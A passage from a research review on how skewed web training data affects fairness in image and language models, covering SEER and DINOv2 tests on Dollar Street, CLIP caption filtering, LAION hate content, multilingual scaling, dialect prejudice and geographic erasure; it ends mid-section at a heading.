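This is good evidence for the weaker version of the inclusion claim, that self-supervised models serve rare groups better than supervised ones do. It gives less support to the claim that they serve all groups equally well, because $\Delta$ uses the average accuracy over all categories, and accuracy on the rare ones could still be much lower than on the common ones. The test on the original categories also trained a final classifier on a large balanced set of labelled images, which developers seldom have for minority groups. With a reasonably large training set, the supervised networks still had higher accuracy on those categories.

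The two studies are compatible because Assran's team unbalanced the batches but kept the collection balanced, while Liu's team unbalanced the collection. *Balancing Representations by Identifying and Generating Under-represented Data* (Laitenberger, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026) tested an unbalanced collection with SimCLR, which had lost 11.2 points from unbalanced batches. It compared two sets of about the same size drawn from 100 ImageNet categories, and average accuracy over seven tests was 31.1% with the balanced set and 31.2% with the unbalanced one. The sets were small and the average again doesn't show accuracy on the rare categories, but the result suggests that ordinary imbalance does much less damage than batches with only a few kinds of image.

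Laitenberger and colleagues also report that adding generated variants of images from sparsely covered regions raised the average by 11.1 points. That gain is doubtful because ordinary SimCLR scores 39.8% elsewhere in the paper on what appears to be the same unbalanced set, which would leave a gain of less than three points.

### When other people's data help

Liu's explanation depends on common images containing something useful for recognising rare ones. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, put this idea into a formula. If $n_g$ is the number of training examples from a group and $n$ is the number from everyone, the error on the group is approximately

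$$a\,n_g^{-p} + b\,n^{-q} + c.$$

The first term shrinks only as the group's own examples are added, the second shrinks as examples from any group are added, and the constant $c$ is the error that remains however much data there is. They fitted the formula to five supervised tasks, two of which make a good contrast.

In the first task, a network decided whether a picture showed something that travels by air or by land. The groups were animals (birds and horses) and vehicles (planes and cars). For animals, the fit gives $a = 3.6$, $p = 0.47$, $b \approx 0$ and $c = 0.001$. In the second task, a model predicted a book's star rating from its review. For reviews of history books, the fit gives $a = 0.026$, $p = 0.074$, $b = 6.25$, $q = 0.37$ and $c = 0.41$. The table uses these fits to predict what happens when 2,500 of 10,000 examples come from the group and a developer adds another 2,500.

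| Training data | Wrong answers on animals | Average error on history reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 from the group, 7,500 from others | 9.2% | 0.631 stars |
| 2,500 more from others | 9.2% | 0.615 stars |
| 2,500 more from the group | 6.7% | 0.614 stars |

More pictures of planes don't help a model recognise birds, presumably because the two have little in common except that both are often pictured against the sky. More reviews of fantasy novels help with reviews of history books almost as much as more history reviews do, since people use many of the same words to praise or criticise any book. Similarly, more data from other groups probably helps a model learn what a minority group shares with everyone, but not what is specific to it, such as a script or a style of dress.

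The formula also gives an answer to anyone who thinks that a small group should have a small share of the data because it has a small weight in the average. If $a$ and $p$ are the same for all groups, the share that minimises the average error over the whole population is proportional to

$$(\text{population share})^{1/(p+1)}.$$

With $p = 0.5$, a group that makes up 0.1% of the population should supply about 1% of the data, because the model learns much more from the group's first examples than from the majority's last ones.

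Rolf and colleagues warn against taking the fitted numbers too literally, because quite different values can fit the same results. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tried similar curves and found them so unstable that they used straight lines instead. They adapted pretrained models with labelled data, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% while keeping the total amount of data fixed. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not its adaptation data included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its adaptation data included none of them.

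The distance between the two groups in the pretrained model's internal representation was a better predictor of which groups would benefit than their scarcity in the original pretraining data, which was not a reliable predictor. If the model represents older and younger patients' X-rays similarly, data from either group serve both. Otherwise, each group needs its own data. These experiments were all supervised, so applying either study's results to self-supervised pretraining is an extrapolation.

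### Transfer and competition between languages

Languages can help each other through shared words, scripts and subject matter, and they can also compete for a model's capacity. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured both effects in 774 training runs on text from Common Crawl. To measure how one language affects another, they trained a model on the target language alone for $d$ = 42 billion tokens. They then trained a model on equal parts of two languages and counted the tokens, $s$, that it needed to predict the target language equally well. The transfer score is

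$$\frac{2d - s}{d}.$$

A score of zero means that the two-language model needed twice as many tokens in total ($2d$). It therefore trained on the same amount of the target language, and the second language neither helped nor hurt. If it needed only $1.6d$ tokens, the score would be 0.4. A negative score means that the second language made learning the target language harder.

English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Related languages such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese also helped each other. But the average score was negative even for pairs with the same script (−0.23), and lower for pairs with different scripts (−0.39). Urdu and Pashto had negative scores with every other language in the comparison. Except between close relatives, a language that helped another didn't necessarily benefit from it in return. The researchers measured only 80 pairs directly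 and estimated the others from related measurements, so individual scores are less certain than the overall pattern.

They also estimated the cost of adding languages without making the existing ones worse. With $K$ languages, $N$ parameters and $D_t$ tokens in each language, the loss on one language is approximately

$$L = L_\infty + A\frac{K^{0.11}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\frac{K^{-0.04}}{D_t^{\beta}}.$$

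The positive exponent on $K$ reflects competition for parameters, and the negative one means that each language needs slightly less text of its own when others are present. Serving four times as many languages takes only about 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total, or 32% less text per language. But the calculation assumes an equal amount of text for every language. In a crawl where one language has thousands of times as much text as another, the rare language's $D_t$ is tiny, and the formula doesn't describe how the shortage affects it.

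The amount of training text in a language can matter more than its share of the total. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on 30 languages and varied the proportion of English. When they fixed the total at 100 billion tokens, more English meant less text in the other languages, and the loss on those languages began to rise once English exceeded about 40%. When they instead kept the other languages at 90 billion tokens and added English, English could reach 60% with hardly any effect on the rest. However, the results for the other languages are a weighted average, which could hide worse performance in the smallest ones.

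Relatedness mattered most when text was scarce. In an experiment on mainly Slavic languages, English and Russian worked equally well as the main language when the main language made up no more than half of the text. At 60% or more, which left very little text for the other languages, Russian was slightly better than English, and a combination of the two was best. A minority language related to one with a lot of text is therefore probably better off than an equally small language with no such relative.

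Evidence is mixed on whether languages compete for a model's capacity. Foroutan and colleagues increased the number of other languages from 25 to 400 in a model with 3 billion parameters, keeping English at 40 billion tokens. The loss on English stayed at 2.678 when the added languages had their natural shares, but rose from 2.675 to 2.707 when the rarer ones had larger shares. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) tested models that read text as images and found that scores on four original languages fell on all five benchmarks as others were added, even though the four kept the same amount of data. A larger model recovered all the losses. The penalty may not be inevitable, because *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the capacity of a model's internal representation need grow only with the logarithm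 of the number of languages. But its experiments still showed a penalty, which varied with the data, the computing and the test.

### What greater scale repairs and what it leaves

If a dataset grows and its proportions stay the same, every group has more examples. Suppose two groups have the same $a$ in the group-error formula, $p = 0.5$, and no help from each other's data, but one has 1,000 times as many examples. If the larger group's error is 1%, the smaller group's is about 32%. With a hundred times as much data for both, the errors fall to 0.1% and 3.2%. The gap shrinks from 31 percentage points to about three, which helps the smaller group considerably, but its error is still 32 times as high. Where groups have a lot in common, the shared term makes the gap smaller from the start.

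Larger models help too, because they have room for rarer patterns. Gu and colleagues found signs of this outside their invented biographies. In the released Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, the larger models could generally answer questions about more obscure subjects.

But a small language may not have a hundred times as much text to collect. If developers already have all of it and increase the rest of the corpus tenfold, each fact that appears only in that language becomes ten times rarer. With the exponent Gu's team measured, a model ten times larger would learn facts about 14 times rarer, slightly more than enough to offset the dilution. A model of the same size would learn fewer of the language's facts than before. Developers can restore the language's share by repeating its text, though each repetition teaches the model less. In experiments by Longpre and colleagues, repetition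 was already slowing improvement in Hindi and Swahili, which are both large languages.

Adding data and parameters also doesn't change the training target, which is to predict the pages in the corpus. A better language model predicts those pages more accurately, including pages that stereotype a group or that a detector has assigned to the wrong language. If most of the text about a group is hostile or pornographic, a model with lower loss on that text imitates it more closely.

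## Tests of fairness in image models trained on uncurated data

The best-known evidence that training on uncurated data makes image models more inclusive comes from Meta's SEER. Goyal and colleagues tested whether it worked as well for women, darker-skinned people and poor households as for everyone else. SEER's gaps on faces were much smaller than those of models trained on ImageNet, but most of the gap between rich and poor homes remained. Later models trained on curated images have done better on images from poor homes, but they differ from SEER in too many other ways to show that curation was the reason.

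### SEER and its baselines

Goyal and colleagues trained SEER on a billion random public Instagram images from outside the EU, using the SwAV method. They made several sizes, including one with 693 million parameters and one with 10 billion. For comparison, they trained the 693-million-parameter network on ImageNet twice, once with labels and once with SwAV. The SwAV baseline has the same method and network as the smaller SEER, so a large difference between the two probably comes from the images.

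### Matching faces

The face test measures how well a network's internal codes distinguish men from women. Goyal and colleagues took 2,982 face images from Casual Conversations, a set of videos whose participants stated their own age and gender. For each face, they found the closest match among 24,108 faces in another collection. The score is the percentage of faces whose closest match had the same gender.

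| Training | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned men | Gap between all men and all women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with labels | 58.2 | 75.1 | 92.7 | 91.1 | 24 |
| ImageNet with SwAV | 50.3 | 71.6 | 93.7 | 92.5 | 31 |
| SEER, 693 million parameters | 78.2 | 93.7 | 97.5 | 94.9 | 9 |
| SEER, 10 billion parameters | 90.3 | 96.8 | 96.1 | 95.4 | 2 |

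The model trained on ImageNet with labels matched about a third of women to a man's face, but only 8% of men to a woman's. The larger SEER model nearly closed this gap. Training with SwAV on ImageNet widened the gap, so most of the improvement must come from SEER's Instagram images, either because there were so many of them or because so many showed people.

Model size also mattered, especially for darker-skinned women. The smaller SEER scored 15.5 points lower on them than on lighter-skinned women, barely better than the 16.9-point gap in the ImageNet model trained with labels. The larger SEER cut the gap to 6.5 points, which fits the theory that larger networks can learn patterns that smaller ones miss.

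### Harmful labels

In another test, Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned each model on labelled ImageNet pictures and had it label the Casual Conversations faces. They counted how often a model labelled a face as an animal, such as "ape" or "swine", or as "prison". The ImageNet model trained with labels gave animal labels to 6.0% of lighter-skinned women and about 2% of each of the other three groups in the table. The larger SEER model did so for at most 0.2% of each group.

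Most of the improvement seems to have come from pretraining without labels, not from using uncurated data. The SwAV model trained on ImageNet already had rates of 0.3% or less, and the smaller SEER's rates were slightly higher, at up to 0.7%.

The larger SEER model also labelled 1.6% of people over 70 "prison". The percentages for that age group are consistent with a total of about 62 images, so the 1.6% was probably a single photograph.

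The results also depend on how researchers adapt the model. The larger SEER gave the labels "face" or "people" to 93.0% of darker-skinned women but only 57.2% of darker-skinned men. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) repeated the test in *DINOv2*, leaving SEER's network unchanged and training only a final classifier on top of it. The figure for darker-skinned men rose to 86.6%, and SEER gave no animal or "prison" labels to anyone. Their own model, also called DINOv2, gave almost none, so the test no longer shows much difference between good models.

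Goyal and colleagues also tested how well the models helped to detect hateful memes. The larger SEER scored 73.4, compared with 68.1 for the smaller network trained on ImageNet with labels. The score is the percentage chance that the system ranks a random hateful meme above a random harmless one. The test doesn't compare how the model treats different groups.

### Household objects in rich and poor homes

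Dollar Street has 38,479 photographs from 63 countries, according to *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2023). Monthly household incomes range from about $27 to $19,671. These figures are estimates of consumption per adult, based on what the households reported.

Goyal and colleagues used 16,073 of the images, from 289 homes in 54 countries. They fine-tuned each model on 127,000 labelled ImageNet pictures and used it to identify the objects in the photographs. They counted a result as correct if the right name was among the model's top five predictions.

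They followed a procedure from *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022), which sorts homes into income groups by calculating

$$\text{round}\left(\frac{\ln(\text{monthly income})}{3}\right).$$

The result is 1, 2 or 3 for every home in the collection. Homes in the low-income group therefore have less than about $90 a month, and those in the high-income group have more than about $1,800.

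Accuracy for low-income homes rose from 48.3% with the ImageNet model to 59.7% with the larger SEER model. For high-income homes, it rose from 77.9% to 86.6%. The gap shrank from 29.6 to 26.9 points.

Goyal and colleagues emphasise relative improvement, which was 24% for low-income homes and 11% for high-income ones. By this measure, SEER helped low-income homes much more. The gap was smaller in percentage points, with gains of 11.4 and 8.7. Errors fell by 22% for low-income homes but by 39% for high-income ones, so by that measure high-income homes gained more. SEER still failed on two in five pictures from low-income homes, compared with about one in seven from high-income ones.

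The larger SEER, with fourteen times as many parameters, did not narrow this gap, which was 26.5 points for the smaller model. It scored 0.2 points higher on low-income homes and 0.6 points higher on high-income ones. The test covered only 289 homes, so differences this small may be noise, but the result contrasts sharply with the face test. One possible explanation is that Instagram has many photographs of darker-skinned women but very few of kitchens in households living on less than $90 a month, so even a larger network has little to learn from.

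### What the comparison with ImageNet can show

These results are good evidence that SEER works better for under-represented groups than a standard ImageNet model does. They don't show that it works equally well for everyone, and it clearly doesn't on images of household objects.

These results also don't show that the improvement came from leaving the data uncurated. SEER's training set was nearly 800 times the size of the standard ImageNet collection. Its images came from Instagram, where people mostly photograph each other, while ImageNet's were chosen to show objects. Goyal and colleagues suggest that this focus on people helped with the face tests. They didn't test a model trained on a curated set of a billion Instagram images, which would be needed to separate these causes. The Dollar Street results also leave out the SwAV model trained on ImageNet, so the training method differs in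 that comparison as well.

Instagram is also a poor stand-in for Common Crawl. Anyone with a phone can post a photograph on Instagram, but Common Crawl only links to pictures on websites that its crawler found and ranked highly enough to fetch. SEER's results could therefore be better or worse than those of a model trained on random images from the crawl.

Dollar Street groups homes by income and region, so it can't be used to measure how well a model performs on the homes of an ethnic minority within a country. A model could do well on images of Slovak homes overall but badly on those of Slovak Roma homes.

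Goyal and colleagues asked developers not to treat their results as approval to use a model. They argued that the right fairness tests depend on the application and that the people responsible for the application need to choose them.

### Curated successors

Meta trained its later image models on selected images instead of random ones. For DINOv2, Oquab and colleagues started with 1.2 billion images from a public archive of crawled web pages. They selected those that most resembled pictures in ImageNet and other curated collections, ending up with 142 million. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a successor with 6.7 billion parameters. Its main training set has 1.69 billion images, which software selected from 17 billion moderated Instagram images to cover a balanced range of visual concepts. Both teams repeated the Dollar Street test on their models.

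| Model | Low-income homes | High-income homes | Gap | Africa | Europe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with labels | 48.3 | 77.9 | 29.6 | 54.2 | 76.2 | 22.0 |
| SEER, 693 million parameters | 59.5 | 86.0 | 26.5 | 66.0 | 84.6 | 18.6 |
| SEER, 10 billion parameters | 59.7 | 86.6 | 26.9 | 65.9 | 85.6 | 19.7 |
| DINOv2 | 67.4 | 90.5 | 23.1 | 74.0 | 89.7 | 15.7 |
| DINOv3 | 69.6 | 90.9 | 21.3 | 76.7 | 90.7 | 14.0 |

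(Oquab and colleagues' text gives larger differences for DINOv2, of 31.7% by income and 25.7% between Africa and Europe, but these don't match their own table.)

DINOv2 did better than the larger SEER for every income group and region, though it was trained on a seventh as many images and has about a ninth as many parameters. A billion uncurated images are therefore not necessary for this kind of fairness. The gap between low-income and high-income homes has kept shrinking in percentage points, but the ratio of their error rates has grown. Errors were 2.3 times as common in low-income homes with the original ImageNet model, which made far more errors in both groups, and are 3.3 times as common with DINOv3.

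The effect of curation on this progress is harder to determine because DINOv2 also has a newer type of network and a different training method. Its selection process may also have given it an advantage on the Dollar Street test, which uses ImageNet's labels, because the process favoured images similar to ImageNet's.

Both teams ran experiments that isolate the effect of curation. Oquab and colleagues trained the same network for the same number of steps on the 142 million curated images and on 142 million random images from the same source. The curated images gave better results on six of seven standard benchmarks. On iNaturalist, where many species are rare, accuracy was 82.3% with curated data and 68.0% with uncurated data. A similar experiment in *DINOv3* used a later version of iNaturalist, and the corresponding accuracies were 87.0% and 70.1%.

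These results suggest that training on random data leaves a model weak on rare things, or at least on rare species. But neither paper reports Dollar Street results for these pairs of models. Testing them on Dollar Street would be the most direct check yet of whether uncurated images make a model fairer, and it would take very little compute compared with the training.

More recent evidence doesn't suggest that general progress in image models will close the income gap by itself. *STAMP* (2026) presents a method for predicting how well image models will handle unfamiliar data, and tests it on 1,600 Dollar Street images. The models the method ranked highest did better for all income groups, but gained more points on images from richer homes. The homes had monthly incomes between $210 and $1,841, so the test left out the poorest homes.

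### Keeping only English captions

There is clearer evidence on one common filter for models that learn from pictures and their captions. The best known of these is OpenAI's CLIP. It turns an image into a list of numbers $x$ and a text into another list $y$, and measures how well they match by their cosine similarity:

$$s = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert\, \lVert y \rVert}.$$

Training raises the score $s$ for an image and its own caption and lowers it for mismatched pairs. The model can then classify an image by choosing the label with the highest $s$ from a list. Nobody has to label the training images by hand, but the method depends on what people wrote about them.

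Developers often train such models only on pairs with English captions. At Google DeepMind, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this choice in *No Filter*. They trained models of the same size for the same number of steps on English pairs only, on pairs in all languages, and on pairs in all languages with captions machine-translated into English. They trained three models on each dataset to check that the differences weren't due to chance.

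| Test (% correct) | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street objects | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Landmarks around the world | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Country of a Dollar Street photograph | 24.4 | 30.1 | 29.2 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |

The English-only model named objects correctly in 29.9% of pictures from homes with less than $200 a month and 62.4% of those from the richest homes. This gap of 32.5 points fell to 27.4 with the translated data, so the English-only filter had lowered accuracy more for the poorest homes than for the richest. These figures aren't comparable with SEER's, because the income groups are different and only the model's first guess counted.

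Removing the English-only filter without translating the captions made almost no difference to overall accuracy on Dollar Street objects. This may be because the test labels were in English, which disadvantaged the multilingual model. Pouget and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to identify the country where a photograph was taken, using only the image embeddings and up to 25 examples per country. The classifier did slightly better with the model trained on untranslated captions than with the one trained on translated captions, and much better with either than with the model trained only on English captions. It seems that the model learned a lot about other countries from the extra images but could use this knowledge to name objects only when it had learned the names in English.

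The translated data improved accuracy on pictures chosen by native speakers of Indonesian, Turkish and Mandarin, but not on those chosen by native speakers of Tamil or Swahili. The web contains little content in Tamil or Swahili, so removing a filter can restore only a little.

Training on the translated global data lowered accuracy on ImageNet, so developers who judge their models mainly by ImageNet would conclude that English-only filtering works. Pouget and colleagues recovered the lost accuracy by pretraining on the global data and finishing with a shorter period on English pairs. With the last sixth of training on English, ImageNet accuracy was 70.3%, about the same as the English-only model's. Landmark accuracy was 45.9%, two points higher than the English-only model's, but most of the improvement from training on global data was lost.

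The title *No Filter* is a slight exaggeration, because even the global data had been filtered somewhat, for example to remove sensitive and personal information. The results held when an added quality filter discarded about 60% of the pairs, so they are evidence only against filtering by language, and curation in general may be harmless or useful.

### Keeping captions that match the picture

Many web captions don't describe their pictures. Developers of open datasets often remove these pairs by running each one through CLIP and keeping it only if the similarity score $s$ is above some threshold. Volunteers built the LAION datasets this way from images and captions in Common Crawl. CLIP filtering was also part of the best method in *DataComp* (2023), a competition to find better filters.

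Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, examined which pairs this filter removes. They applied it to 12.8 million pairs from DataComp's collection, which also comes from Common Crawl, and set the threshold at 0.243 to keep the top 30%.

English captions passed 48% of the time. They made up 35.5% of the captions before filtering, so their share afterwards would be about

$$35.5\% \times \frac{0.48}{0.30} \approx 57\%.$$

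Captions in all other languages together would have passed only about 20% of the time. This is unsurprising, since OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions, but it means a filter with no explicit language rule can have much the same effect as an English-only rule. Pairs from websites with non-Western country domains also tended to have low pass rates.

The CLIP filter removed captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" and "transgender" more often than captions with other identity terms. C4's blocklist had the same effect on text, but CLIP has no list of banned words. CLIP may be worse at matching these captions to what is visible in a picture, or they may come from websites with worse captions.

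Hong and colleagues studied faces with software that guesses age and gender. Images of men outnumbered images of women by 42% before filtering and by 64% afterwards. They call this "exclusion amplification", because the filter removes a larger share of images from groups that already have fewer. The pattern doesn't hold for every group, since images that their method classified as showing Black people passed the filter more often than those classified as showing white people. Images classified as showing Asian people passed least often.

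Other models predicted these categories, and they make more mistakes on some groups than on others. Hong and colleagues also point out that their results don't show what causes the differences; pages about one group may have better captions, for example. They didn't train models on the data before and after filtering, so the effect of filtering on downstream fairness is unknown.

*DataComp* includes some face tests of models trained on filtered data. On a standard set of faces, the models mistook Black men for women 20.7% of the time, East Asian men 19.3% and Southeast Asian men 17%. Faces in the training images were blurred for privacy, which may partly explain these errors.

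### Harmful content in LAION

A filter that checks whether a caption matches its picture does not remove captions that are accurate but hateful. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compared the rate of hateful captions in two LAION datasets, one with 400 million image-caption pairs and a later one with about 2 billion. A hate speech classifier flagged 0.298% of 3.2 million captions from the smaller set and 0.344% of 12.8 million from the larger, an increase of about 15%. Allowing for sampling error, the paper puts the increase at 12% or more.

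Birhane and colleagues conclude that scale makes hateful content worse. It does increase the amount, from about 1.2 million flagged captions to about 8 million. But size alone doesn't change the proportion of hateful captions, so the LAION team must have selected the data differently. Birhane and colleagues mention that the team lowered the CLIP threshold from 0.30 to 0.28 for the larger set, and may also have drawn on worse parts of Common Crawl. The warning is still useful in practice, because developers who need more data often relax their standards.

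The classifier is also imperfect. One example it scored as hateful is a political headline about government spending on "illegal immigrants", which is hostile but much milder than most hate speech. Nobody had tested its accuracy on different varieties of English, and similar classifiers have often misclassified African American Language as abuse.

In a related audit, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), the same team tested models trained on the two datasets. They showed each model 597 portraits and gave it eight labels to choose from, including "human being" and "criminal". With the larger dataset, ImageNet accuracy rose by 1.5 points, but the average probability of "human being" halved. In one set of results, the average probability of "criminal" for Black men rose from 0.22 to 0.65.

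That result is alarming, but the test exaggerates small changes in similarity. Models like CLIP usually multiply each similarity by about 100 before converting it into a probability. For a single image, increasing the similarity between the face and the word "criminal" by only 0.02 would be enough to move the probability from 0.22 to 0.65. The comparison also uses only one model per dataset, and another training run might have given a different result.

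Other face tests were much more reassuring. The models in *DataComp* gave human faces non-human labels with a probability of at most 0.1%, although their training data also came from Common Crawl and went through CLIP filtering. The rate of harmful labels seems to depend heavily on the list of labels researchers offer, so a low rate with one list doesn't show that a model is safe with another.

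## What unequal web data does to language models

A language model can serve a group badly by being less accurate in its language or dialect, by associating its members with stereotypes, or by leaving the group out. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls lower accuracy a quality-of-service harm and stereotyping a representational harm. The evidence that unequal web data is responsible is strongest for accuracy. For stereotypes and omissions, researchers have mostly shown that a model's output is skewed in the same direction as its training text, and later stages of training also have some influence.

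### Accuracy and web share

Burkert and colleagues at the language-services company RWS tested 53 models on translation. Each model translated English sentences into 29 other languages and then back into English. Three small language models compared each original sentence with the final one and scored from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning had survived. These three models only had to process English, so their scores should be about as reliable for Fijian as for French. On a sample of 300 sentences, their average score had a correlation of 0.78 with the average score from three professional linguists, and the agreement was just as good for low-resource languages (those with little digital text).

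On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score on the hardest 50 sentences was 0.88 for German and 0.87 for French, but 0.31 for Guarani, 0.30 for Quechua and 0.29 for Fijian. A score of 0.29 is about 2.2 on the judges' original scale, where 2 means that a substantial part of the meaning is missing or wrong.

The correlation between a language's score and the logarithm of its share of Common Crawl pages was 0.86, so web share statistically accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in scores between languages. Going by German and Fijian alone, the score falls by about 0.12 each time the share falls tenfold. The correlation was nearly the same among Indo-European languages (0.86) and among all the others (0.84), so the overall correlation doesn't just reflect a difference between European languages and the rest.

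The test can't separate a model's skill from the difficulty of translating between English and a very different language. It also misses errors that cancel out when the text is translated there and back. Web share doesn't fully explain the scores either. Maltese has one of the smallest shares in the test but scored about 0.74, which Burkert and colleagues attribute to carefully translated text and the institutional support that comes with being an official EU language.

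The gap between high-resource and low-resource languages is closing. The average score for low-resource languages rose from 0.33 for the oldest models in the test, released in 2024, to 0.51 for the newest, released by June 2026. The average for high-resource languages rose from 0.82 to 0.85. The best recent models reach about 0.74 on low-resource languages. Some of the narrowing occurred because the high-resource scores had little room to rise, but the improvement in the low-resource scores is large.

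Other tests from 2026 show that the gap depends heavily on the model. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) translated text through sequences of languages. Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 93.0 on sequences of high-resource languages and 79.4 on low-resource ones. The next-best model on the low-resource sequences, Qwen3.5-397B, averaged 64.4. *LoWAgent* (2026) tested models that operate websites on a user's behalf, in English and five low-resource languages. Closed models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, lost accuracy outside English, but less than open models did. This difference matters because many researchers and small developers can only afford open models.

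Developers typically train open models on public crawl datasets. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), which compares 30 languages, concludes that these models' ability in each language largely follows the amount of text in those datasets. It adds that matching English performance in the smallest languages will require data from other sources.

The evidence on English dialects is older and more limited. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon et al., 2026) summarises a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave worse replies to informal prompts in some dialects, partly because they understood the prompts less well. It also cites a benchmark on which models consistently scored lower in African American Language (AAL) than in standard American English. Neither result measures the gap in current models, which have had far more training.

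### Judgements about people who write in AAL

A model that processes a dialect well may still rate the people who use it less favorably. Linguists have long tested people for this bias by playing them recordings in different dialects and asking them to describe the speakers. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues adapted the method to language models. They gave models texts in African American Language and in standard American English, including pairs with the same meaning, using prompts that never mentioned race. They then measured how much probability the models gave to different words for describing the writer.

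For a trait such as "lazy", the measure is the average over the texts of

$$\log\frac{P(\text{trait} \mid \text{AAL version})}{P(\text{trait} \mid \text{standard version})}.$$

The score is zero if the dialect makes no difference, and about 0.69 if the trait is twice as likely after the AAL version. The models associated AAL with more negative traits. They also matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs and, in a hypothetical murder case, chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in AAL. Larger models did no better. Training on human feedback made the models more positive about African Americans when a prompt mentioned race but did not remove the negative associations with the dialect, so the gap between the two widened.

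Kondapally and colleagues repeated the experiment with three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. They used 2,019 tweets in AAL, each with a version in standard English that crowd workers had written. The models rated every tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The size of the difference is

$$d = \frac{\text{average difference in rating}}{\text{standard deviation of the differences}}.$$

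If the standard versions score 0.6 points higher on average and the differences have a standard deviation of one point, $d$ is 0.6, which researchers usually call a medium effect.

When the models rated each tweet separately, $d$ was about 0.59 to 0.69 for articulateness and below 0.2 for determination. When they rated both versions of a tweet side by side, most of the differences grew, and DeepSeek-V3's values of $d$ rose by 52% on average. This is worrying because employers who use a model to rank applicants are asking it to make this kind of comparison. But some versions of Llama didn't show the increase consistently when the prompt didn't name the dialect.

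The pairs may also differ in more than dialect. Crowd workers who rewrite a tweet in standard English probably correct its spelling and punctuation too, and the largest differences were for articulation, incoherence and lack of sophistication, the traits that untidy spelling would affect most. Some of the measured prejudice may therefore be against casual writing. That explanation works less well for the adjectives and jobs in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), where models described AAL writers as "lazy", "dirty" or "stupid" more often, with the biggest differences in Claude Haiku and Llama 3.2. When the models could assign any job, they tended to make AAL writers musicians or construction workers, and writers of standard English teachers, counsellors or journalists.

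### Countries and languages that go missing

Researchers have long treated omitting a group as a harm, though it is harder to notice than an insult. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) traces the idea to media studies in the 1970s, when scholars argued that a group's absence from television denied it a social existence.

In *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023) measured how much language models under-represent some countries. They gave ten models 955 variations on the phrase "I live in" and recorded the probability of each of 127 countries as the next words. They compared these probabilities with each country's share of the world's English speakers. GPT-2, for example, assigned Canada nine times the probability of Pakistan, though Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers.

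A country counts as erased if its share of English speakers, $p_i^{\text{true}}$, is more than three times the model's probability, $p_i$. The overall score adds up the shortfalls of the erased countries:

$$\text{erasure} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{erased}} p_i^{\text{true}} \log\frac{p_i^{\text{true}}}{p_i}.$$

A country with 6% of the English speakers and a probability of 1% would add $0.06 \times \log 6$, or about 0.11. There were 105 countries that no model erased, while all ten models erased Eswatini, Madagascar, Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda.

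Schwöbel and colleagues also counted how often each country's name occurs in the Pile, the public corpus used to train EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX. This let them compare the population, the corpus and the model.

| Comparison | Erasure |
|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX measured against the population | 0.46 |
| The Pile measured against the population | 0.46 |
| GPT-NeoX measured against the Pile | 0.08 |

The model reproduced the corpus closely, including its omissions. Larger models were no better, as expected when models are trained to match the corpus.

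All ten models were research models from 2023 or earlier, and few people now use a model to finish the sentence "I live in". A more current form of the problem arises when a model has to choose one group's customs to represent a whole country. *Common to Whom?* (2026) asked models about Indian customs that differ by region, without naming a region. The models tended to answer with customs from Central and North India. They chose those of West India about 0.73 times as often as an even split would predict, and those of East India 0.82 times as often. The paper attributes this partly to Hindi, spoken mostly in the north and centre, having 10 to 100 times as much text in Common Crawl as languages such as Assamese, Odia and Kannada. It also mentions the dominance of Bollywood, which would affect what people write about India in any language.

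A model can also replace a small language with a larger neighbour. *Quantifying Cross-Lingual Interference* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.1 on Kamtapuri, a language of North Bengal that shares its script and many of its words with Bengali. The models translated up to 88% of the test material correctly. But when they wrote Kamtapuri without being shown examples, they got its distinctive word forms right 0% of the time, compared with over 96% for standard Bengali. With five examples they reached 10%, and they replaced 71% of the Kamtapuri vocabulary with related Bengali words.

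The paper concludes that the models know Kamtapuri but have a bias toward the larger language. That doesn't quite follow, because a model that knew only Bengali could probably understand much of Kamtapuri, which is closely related, just as a Spanish speaker can often read Portuguese. It would then write Bengali when asked to reply in Kamtapuri. Either way, a Kamtapuri speaker who asks for text in Kamtapuri gets something close to Bengali.

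Some languages have hardly any text for a model to learn from. *NE-BERT* (2026) describes a model for nine languages of Northeast India whose training data included only 2,463 sentences of Kokborok and 1,002 of Pnar. According to the paper, the model may produce plausible but wrong output in the smallest languages, and Assamese and Meitei may dominate the others. So even a language with very little text compared with Hindi, such as Assamese, can crowd out smaller languages in a regional model.

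### How much the corpus causes

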